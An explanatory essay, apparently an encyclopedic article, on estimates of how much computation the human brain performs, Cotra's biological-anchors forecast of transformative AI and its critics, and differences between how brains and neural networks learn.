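Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely because the brain's components are so far from the limit. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel gives the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared using the bound to using the world's population to cap the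 number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. But he thought the bound was a helpful reply to people who say we have no idea how much computing the brain does.

### From 10¹² to 10²⁸

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. AI Impacts found published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, but it has not substantially updated its survey since 2015.

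| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina calculation | 10¹⁴ (instructions) |
| Spikes, firing and learning | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Landauer's limit at 20 watts | 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
| Simulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
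| Simulation of electrical detail within cells | 10²² |
| Simulation that includes the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the last three figures in 2008 as estimates of the computing needed to emulate a brain. Most of the spread comes from the level of detail, since a more detailed simulation takes more computing and there is no natural point at which to stop adding detail. They estimated that simulating single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Copying a particular person's brain may require a lot of detail, but building a machine that only has to do the same tasks may not.

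Most estimates that concern tasks fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the estimates come from multiplying synapses by spikes, and if that method is wrong, so are all of those estimates.

### What the figures leave out

Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and ran at a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The H100, released in 2022, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But one H100 has too little memory to run a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses.

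Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take 1,250 chips. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, also limits speed. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so the 1,250 chips could use every weight only about 40 times per second. Each reading could serve many copies of the network at once, but that would not make any one copy faster. The brain avoids this problem because each synapse both stores its weight and applies it.

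Carlsmith's figures are estimates of the compute needed to run a system. The most important thing they leave out is the software, which developers have to find through training. He gives the example of an image network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates as one input to a forecast based on training compute.

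### Whether the brain is close to the best possible

Some people cite the brain's energy use in arguments about a ceiling on AI. *Brain Efficiency* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits for a computer of its size and power. If Cannell is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible hardware improvements by the time a machine matches a person. If the brain is a million times less efficient than it could be, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested, hardware could keep improving long after that.

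The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), says the brain's huge energy use is a reason to presume that it is highly optimised. But brains had to evolve as living cells in salty water, so even the best brain that could evolve may be far from the best possible computer.

Cannell's calculation has three main steps:

1. A bit erased at Landauer's limit is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Reliable bits need about one electronvolt each, around 50 times the limit at room temperature.
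2. A synapse multiplies with continuously varying signals. To match eight-bit precision it needs about 100,000 charged particles, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.
3. Each nanometre of wire has to copy the bit from the one before and pay for it again, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

He assumes the brain runs on about 10 watts and concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

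*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes each step. Storing a bit reliably takes more energy, but a machine can recover some of it when it erases the bit. Physics does not require multiplication to use continuous signals, and the minimum energy for a digital eight-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 for a synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

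Cannell replied in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post that he meant only conventional computers, which do not recover the energy, and that hardly anyone is working on other kinds. He accepted that he should have said so more consistently. His claim is therefore about engineering, and future inventions could overturn it.

Ordinary cables are evidence against even the narrower claim. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports that one entrant in a prize contest on Cannell's argument calculated the losses in 100 metres of coaxial cable. With one watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, well below the minimum of about 10 in Cannell's model. The cable is over two centimetres thick, so it would be useless inside a chip, but a limit set by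 physics should apply to it too.

Steven Byrnes, another prizewinner, explained the flaw in the third step. When the voltage at one end of a very short wire changes slowly enough, the voltage along the whole wire changes with it, so no part has to copy a bit from the part before it. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible.

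### Machines that use more power

The contest described in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* tested Cannell's claim that the brain is "near the pareto frontier for practical 10W computers". A design on the Pareto frontier cannot improve in one respect, such as speed, without getting worse in another, such as energy use. Even if Cannell is right, a machine can be faster than the brain by using more energy, because it doesn't have to run on what a body can eat.

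Cannell estimates that an artificial brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's top speed of 1,000 cycles per second. At a million cycles per second, it would think 1,000 times as fast and use about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens. At a billion cycles per second, it would need 10 megawatts, and a machine the size of a brain would become hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers could spread the parts out to cool them, but signals would then take longer to travel between them.

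A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains at 20 watts each. Even if its chips did 1,000 times less useful computing per joule than neurons, it could do as much useful computing as 5,000 brains. At that efficiency, a machine that matched one brain would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cannell argues mainly against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable almost overnight on the hardware it already has. He does not claim that machines can never far exceed people. When a critic replied that the AI's owners could make more chips, Cannell answered that this takes time, and that Nvidia did not yet make a million top-end chips a year. In 2024, however, the four largest American cloud companies bought about 1.3 million of them. A shortage of chips can delay powerful AI, but it does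 not permanently limit what AI can do.

Software could still limit AI if no program can use computing power much better than the brain does. Cannell believes that the brain is reasonably efficient in this respect too, but calls his argument for this "softer and less quantitative". A data centre with the computing power of 5,000 brains may also be no wiser than one person if it can only run 5,000 copies of the same mind.

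## From the brain's computing to a date for AI

A date for AI depends on how much compute it takes to train a suitable system and when somebody will be able to pay for that compute. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), was the most influential attempt to estimate both. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she defined as AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind an economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%. When she posted the draft online, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

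The method has five steps:

1. Choose some biological anchors, quantities from biology that might indicate how much compute training needs.
2. Turn each anchor into a range of training compute, assuming the algorithms of 2020.
3. Give each anchor a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and combine the ranges.
4. For each later year, estimate how far better algorithms will have lowered the requirement and how much compute a developer could afford.
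5. Read off the probability that the requirement is below the affordable amount.

Cotra used six anchors. If 40% of the combined range for 2045 lies below the amount of computing a developer could buy that year, the method gives a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2045.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
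| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

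The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

### A childhood's worth of compute

The lifetime anchor assumes that a network can learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This was only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She then raised the figure twice.

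First she multiplied it by 1,000, which gives 10²⁷. She called this choice somewhat arbitrary but gave several reasons for a large increase. Existing networks needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had learned from about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language, which a network would have to learn. Her last reason came from Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, who had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. They also typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, which is the closer comparison to training a network.

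The second increase was based on an economic argument. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money from a less capable one. So she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's range, and the median of what remained was 10²⁸ FLOP.

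This is good evidence against amounts that companies had already tried. It is weaker evidence against 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, because nobody had trained a network on that scale by 2020 and a company could not be sure what it would get for the money.

### Networks the size of a brain

For the three neural-network anchors, the brain is used only to estimate the size of the network. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. A language model would take in about three or four words in that time. The figure is ten times her central estimate for the brain because she allowed for networks being less efficient. Judging by the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses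 in the brain.

Larger networks need more examples. From theory and past experiments, she estimated that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Here F is the compute needed to run the system for one subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the system needs before it is clear whether a change to it helped. This is clear almost at once for a network that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that runs a company.

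With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, that comes to 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. Scott Alexander uses a rounder 10³⁰ in *Biological Anchors*.

The middle values of the three horizons are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. Each is about 1,000 times the one before, so the compute required also rises about 1,000-fold at each step. With the middle values above for the other inputs, a 32-second horizon requires 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra used a range for every input, including the exponent, so her medians are not products of the middle values. They are about 10³¹ FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium and 10³⁸ for the long. The median for the long horizon is about ten million times the median for the short one, a far larger difference than the uncertainty about the brain's computing that Carlsmith spent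 most of his report trying to reduce.

### Which horizon

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts with the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand, so a network would have to acquire the ability through training, a process called meta-learning. Animals evolved this ability through selection for survival and reproduction, over generations that lasted months or years. If training works in a similar way, it may take months of experience to tell which of two networks learns better.

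But there are ways to shorten the wait. People can judge a network's actions on the spot, just as parents can approve of a child brushing her teeth without waiting decades to see whether it helped. A network can also imitate experts, and long tasks may break up into short ones. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, gave the example in *Forecasting transformative AI* of a model that learns to read a partly finished essay and write a good next sentence. It can then write a whole essay by repeating this step, without ever practising on whole essays. Karnofsky wrote that reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and that some of them thought its horizons were too long.

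Most training would probably mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. Some share of the training examples goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the rest goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody in 2020 could measure which share was closer to the truth. Her weights, with the most on the medium horizon, are a compromise between these possibilities.

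### The genome and evolution

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution found the plan for a brain by searching among fairly short descriptions. The genome anchor assumes that a model could likewise have only 750 million trainable parameters while computing as much as a brain and learning over horizons of years.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, and she had some evidence against the anchor. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. She calculated that if the anchor were right, a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain could master new video games as fast as people do after a few million dollars of training. Researchers had tried to build such a network, but none had succeeded. Under the ordinary formula, the training would cost $200 million, which would explain why.

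The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, or somewhat more than 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average animal over that time was like a nematode worm, which has several thousand synapses and might do 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at once:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

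Large brains make little difference to the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s together, less than the worms' 10²⁵, and people did not exist for most of the period.

She thought that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would very probably be enough, because training had already proved much more efficient than evolution. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training used less compute than the world's animals use in a second. If developers' methods were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

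### When developers can pay

The second half of the method projects three trends. For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising photographs fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She expected slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly on a model that does not exist yet, as they can on a benchmark like AlexNet's. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also capped the total gain, at 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

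According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the report assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. It also assumes that spending on one training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* argues that $1 billion was too high a starting point.

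By a rough calculation, the median requirement for the medium horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2044. By then, better algorithms would have cut it a thousandfold, the most allowed for this anchor, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A dollar bought at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy about 8 × 10¹⁹ by then. The American economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows by 3% a year, 1% of it will be about $430 billion in 2044, which would buy 3.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, just enough. The same arithmetic gives 2028 for the lifetime anchor's median, while the evolution anchor's is still too expensive in 2100.

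The full calculation spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, it gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. That median now looks much too late, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes.

Other people got very different dates from the same model. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recalled changing the values he disagreed with in the spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, "superforecasters", people with a strong record on other questions, predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that using their predictions also changed the model's output substantially, even with the anchors unchanged.

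*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes a review in which David Roodman criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach to combining the anchors. A weighted mixture treats the anchors as competing hypotheses, so it keeps some probability near 10²⁸ and some near 10⁴¹. If they were independent, equally noisy measurements of the same quantity, the standard method would average their exponents, and those two anchors would combine into a fairly confident estimate near 10³⁴·⁵. A mixture seems more reasonable because the anchors rest on incompatible ideas about how training works. But the result then depends heavily on the weights, which are one person's judgement.

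### The 20-watt objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. Each forecaster corrects the previous one's choice of biological quantity but, in Yudkowsky's view, repeats the same mistake.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that equal use of a resource proves nothing when two systems use it differently. Nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because neurons use energy to pump charged particles through membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. He argued that brains and AI systems also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their power only because we know less about the details.

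He thought the date depends on three things: how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph. They have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

He also argued that such estimates will usually be too high if they are based on the most efficient method known today, because knowledge accumulates and developers keep looking for methods that need less computation. He had thought this in 2006 about someone's estimate that evolution had needed around 10⁴³ operations, although he did not know then which more efficient method would succeed.

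The report does allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky considered a steady halving time a poor model of them. Applied to the past, it would imply that a program using only the techniques of 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016. He found this absurd. He identified a real weakness, because Hernandez and Brown measured how much the compute needed for a task fell after networks could already do it. Their method cannot measure the value of an idea that first makes a task possible.

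### How far the objection reaches

The 20-watt parallel is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a resource can help to date an invention only if a lack of it delays the invention. People could supply a machine with 20 watts long before there were computers, so a lack of power never held AI back. A lack of compute did, at least in part, since networks improved greatly when developers could afford to train larger ones.

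Comparisons of energy also have some use. Christiano's range of 10 to 1,000 times nature's energy use would suggest that a machine equal to a brain needs between 200 watts and 20 kilowatts. This is a reasonable guess about the machine's electricity use, but it gives no date. It also shows how imprecise such comparisons are, since if hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, a hundredfold range of compute corresponds to about 17 years of falling prices.

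The parallel applies most directly to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take their totals from biology. The neural-network anchors take only the size of the model from the brain and get the amount of training from experiments with networks. Someone could use a different estimate of size and keep the rest of the calculation. But these anchors still assume that a network has to be about as large as a brain, and Yudkowsky expected a competent designer to need much less.

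Karnofsky replied that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the estimates. He titled one defence of the method *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this view, the report estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, using methods much like those of 2020, though they might well find a cheaper way first. If they do, as Yudkowsky claims they will, AI would arrive before the calculated date, which could still serve as a rough upper limit.

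This is a good defence of the calculation as a limit, provided that brute force would work at all. Karnofsky admitted that it might not, for instance because developers cannot set up enough practice at the most important tasks, however much compute they buy. It is a worse defence of how he and Cotra used the result. He wrote in 2021 that his best guesses about dates were similar to the report's, although he suspected that its estimates were too late. Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the report's median of about 2050 had been close to her overall view. If 2050 was a rough upper limit, their best guess should have been earlier.

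### What evolution's success can show

The evolution anchor is supposed to be the safest upper limit, since evolution did produce human brains. There are two reasons to doubt this.

The evolution anchor's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Real animals also had an ocean to swim in, food to find and predators to avoid, and developers who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate these things or find a substitute. If a simulation used 10⁹ FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings and 10⁴ for its neurons, the total would be 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Nobody knows how much detail would be necessary. A language model needs no simulated ocean, because people have already written its training text, but the evolution anchor doesn't account for shortcuts like this.

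Cotra thought it likely that the model would take most of the compute, and pointed out that developers could also save a lot of it. The number of animals in nature depends on the food supply, not on how many a search for intelligence requires, and an animal with a better brain may still die by accident. An artificial search could use smaller populations and fairer tests. Karnofsky considered the anchor very conservative for a similar reason, since machine learning improves a model much faster than natural selection does.

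The other reason is a selection effect. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the people on that planet will look back on an unbroken series of successes, just as we do. So our existence does not show that evolution usually succeeds within a billion years. If the odds are that low, a developer who repeated evolution's search once would probably fail. To be likely to succeed, they might have to repeat it about a trillion times, which would raise the computation required from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁵³.

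Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence undistorted by this effect. Octopuses and crows can solve difficult problems, and their intelligence evolved largely independently of ours. Observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so clever octopuses are evidence that some kinds of intelligence evolve easily, at least once animals have neurons. They are much weaker evidence about the last steps, such as language, because only our lineage completed them, and about the first neurons, because octopuses and people may have inherited them from a common ancestor.

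How much we can infer from our own existence also depends on how we should reason from it, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour theories on which there are more observers. This strongly favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily, since many more planets would then have observers. Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. This gives little reason to prefer the theory that intelligence evolves easily, because whether or not it does, all observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet.

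The selection effect is much less of a problem for the lifetime anchor, because we can watch billions of children learn, and nearly all of them succeed. If luck was involved, it was in producing the genome they start with.

### Birds, planes and the lifetime anchor

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) defended the lifetime anchor against many people's expectation that AI will need far more than a lifetime's compute because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He replied that someone in the 19th century could have used birds to make the same case against flying machines. Birds flap, twist and fold their wings, adjust individual feathers, repair themselves and refuel on seeds. Engineers built planes without understanding most of this. They needed an engine with enough power for its weight, and once they had one, a simple design with a propeller and fixed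 wings worked.

The engine of the Wrights' first aeroplane produced roughly 110 watts per kilogram (about 12 horsepower from about 80 kilograms), similar to the flight muscles of some birds. By analogy, transformative AI might arrive soon after developers can train a brain-sized network for about as long as a person learns.

Kokotajlo also thought that 5% was too little weight for the lifetime anchor, especially after the thousandfold increase. He suggested treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as a loose upper limit and spreading 85% of the probability evenly over the 17 or so orders of magnitude between that and what developers could already afford. Each order of magnitude then gets 5%, and the five or so around the lifetime anchor get about 25% in total. This method uses no evidence about which amounts are more plausible, so it is only a starting point, but it shows that Cotra's weight required strong evidence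 against the anchor.

The analogy is a good reply to anyone who infers a huge compute requirement from the brain's complexity alone. Evolution builds things out of living cells and modifies what is already there, so much of the complexity may have nothing to do with the task. The analogy is less convincing as support for a particular amount of compute, because no known law relates intelligence to compute. In flight, physics relates the power an aircraft needs to its weight, speed and wing shape, and the same laws apply to birds. The Wrights also had to work out how to control an aircraft, and a better engine would not have solved that problem.

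A baby's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network usually starts with random weights. Kokotajlo's argument works only if engineers can easily make up for this inheritance with better designs or a modest amount of extra training. The genome's 750 megabytes limit how much information a child inherits, and much of that information concerns other organs, but a description that short can still be very hard to find.

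## Differences in how brains and networks learn

The lifetime anchor assumes that a network learns at least as efficiently as a child, but today's networks need far more language than any child hears. They also learn by a different rule, usually stop learning once their developers release them, and lack what babies inherit from evolution. Sceptics cite all four differences as reasons to expect progress in networks to stall. But a difference may only make an ability more expensive to train, which would delay AI without limiting what it can eventually do.

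### Words heard and words read

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month. In homes with little talk, the figure may be a tenth of that, yet children there still learn to talk and can pick up the rules of a new board game. A keen reader may take in another ten million words a year from reading.

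*Motif 3* (2026) describes a current model with a training set of about 12.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 9 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child of five, little talk at home | 6 million |
| Child of five, a lot of talk at home | 60 million |
| Literate 20-year-old, upper estimate | 400 million |
| Motif 3 | 9 trillion |

The model has read over 20,000 times as many words as the 20-year-old has heard and read. This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns law, chemistry, programming and several languages. A fairer test is to train a network on about as many words as a child encounters and measure what it learns.

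The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers started from an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and the same sentence with "is". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

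*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews these studies and reports best scores of 81% for networks trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the combined judgement of a group reaches 96%. So a network can learn most of this grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

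Language models trained on small amounts of text do poorly on the constructions that linguists argue about. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier. They follow the structure of the sentence rather than the order of its words. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few revealing examples to work out such rules from statistics, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Models trained on under 100 million words barely beat chance at forming these questions, and in one study going from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, but have not shown he was right either. Models trained on trillions of words form these questions easily, so the problem is how much text they need to learn to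 do it.

The latest rounds of the competition have not closed the gap. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word category beat the organisers' baselines, which included the previous year's winning design. Some models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on GLUE, a broader set of language tests. The organisers also found that models trained on so little data did not reliably develop the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Earlier work suggests that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

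For 2026, the BabyLM organisers added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). By 6 May, a model in the 100-million-word category had the best score on a BLiMP-style test in any of the three languages, 80.75% in English, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

These comparisons favor networks in that they can go over the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes, so a model given 100 million words may process a billion in total, while a child hears most sentences once. But children have an advantage too, because they can see what people are talking about and answer back.

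Better text does not seem to explain why children learn language better than networks do. Bazin and colleagues trained one small model on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and another on the same amount of Wikipedia, and both got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Either children learn from the same words in a different way, or they use something that a transcript leaves out.

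### Buying data with compute

Developers can make up for some missing data with extra computing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much a network could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing. The best method repeated the data many times, used larger networks with stronger safeguards against memorising, and averaged the predictions of several networks trained separately. Averaging helps because the networks make partly different mistakes. This method needed about a fifth as much data as the standard one to predict text equally well. Training one smaller network to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

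Seven independent gains of this size would multiply to a factor of about 99,000, close to the ratio of Motif 3's training text to 100 million words. Nobody has shown that seven such gains exist or that they would multiply. But a fivefold saving in data from fairly simple changes suggests that developers had not tried hard to use less data while text was plentiful.

Training text will not stay plentiful. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, a model can produce its own practice by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. This doesn't help a model learn the unwritten habits of a particular company, or a craft that only a few dozen people practise. Networks' greater need for data than brains therefore mostly makes training more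 expensive where text or automatic checking is abundant. Where both are scarce, it could limit what networks can learn if they learn as today's do.

### Whether brains could use backpropagation

In 1989 Francis Crick argued that the brain was unlikely to adjust its synapses by passing errors backwards, as backpropagation does.

One reason is the "weight transport" problem. Suppose unit B feeds unit C through a weight of 2. If the error at C is 0.3, backpropagation sends 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 back to B. A computer can look up the weight, but a synapse carries signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second pathway from C to B with a strength of 2, and would have to keep the two equal as they changed.

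Timing is also a problem for the idea that brains learn as these networks do. A network stores the activity of every unit during the forward pass, then stops taking in data while it computes the corrections, whereas a person watching a film keeps taking in new information without such pauses. Finally, the network's errors are precise numbers that can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes.

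Researchers have found ways around each difficulty. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights and found that small networks still learned. The forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones, so the corrections pointed in roughly the right direction. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues (2018) showed that the method did poorly on large sets of photographs. Mohamed Akrout and colleagues (2019) let the backward weights learn as well, using only signals available at each connection, and came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

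Other proposals do without a separate error signal. Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues suggested in 2020 that feedback might nudge neurons towards better activity, and that synapses could then learn from the resulting change. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm drops the backward pass. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, so no error has to travel between layers. A network trained this way recognised handwritten digits about as well as a comparable network trained by backpropagation, but training took roughly three times as many passes through the data. The algorithm also generalised slightly worse on several of the small problems Hinton tried.

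Some evidence suggests that living brains have the kind of signals needed to tailor corrections to individual neurons. Valerio Francioni and colleagues (2023) trained mice to turn an image on a screen by raising the activity of a few chosen neurons and lowering that of others. The dendrites of these neurons received signals related to reward and error, and the sign of the signal depended on whether the neuron's activity had to rise or fall. The study does not show that corrections pass through many layers, as they do in backpropagation.

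Even if brains use nothing like backpropagation, this alone would not limit machines, which can use any learning rule that works. It would matter only if the brain's rule could learn things that backpropagation cannot, or learn from much less data. In 2023, Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that language models may have a better learning algorithm than the brain, because they know far more than any one person despite having about a hundredth as many connections.

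The models were also trained on far more text than any person reads, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning algorithm. Brains and networks may be solving opposite problems. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a 32-year-old has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. A network with a trillion weights trained on 12.5 trillion tokens has 12.5 tokens for every weight. A learning rule that packs a lot of data into few connections may work poorly when there is little data and many connections.

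Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024) give some support to this idea. They simulated networks that first settle into the activity they should have produced and then change their weights to match. In several tasks like those that animals face, these networks learned from fewer examples than networks trained with backpropagation, and they forgot less of what they had already learned when they learned something new. The experiments were small, and no language model of practical size uses the method, but the results leave open the possibility that the learning rule explains part of the data gap.

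### Learning after training

People's synapses keep changing throughout life, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. If a user explains how their office works, the explanation stays in the model's context, the text it reads before producing each new token. A new conversation starts without that explanation unless another system has saved it.

Training a network on new material can destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a network to add one to other numbers, but it soon lost that ability when they taught it to add two.

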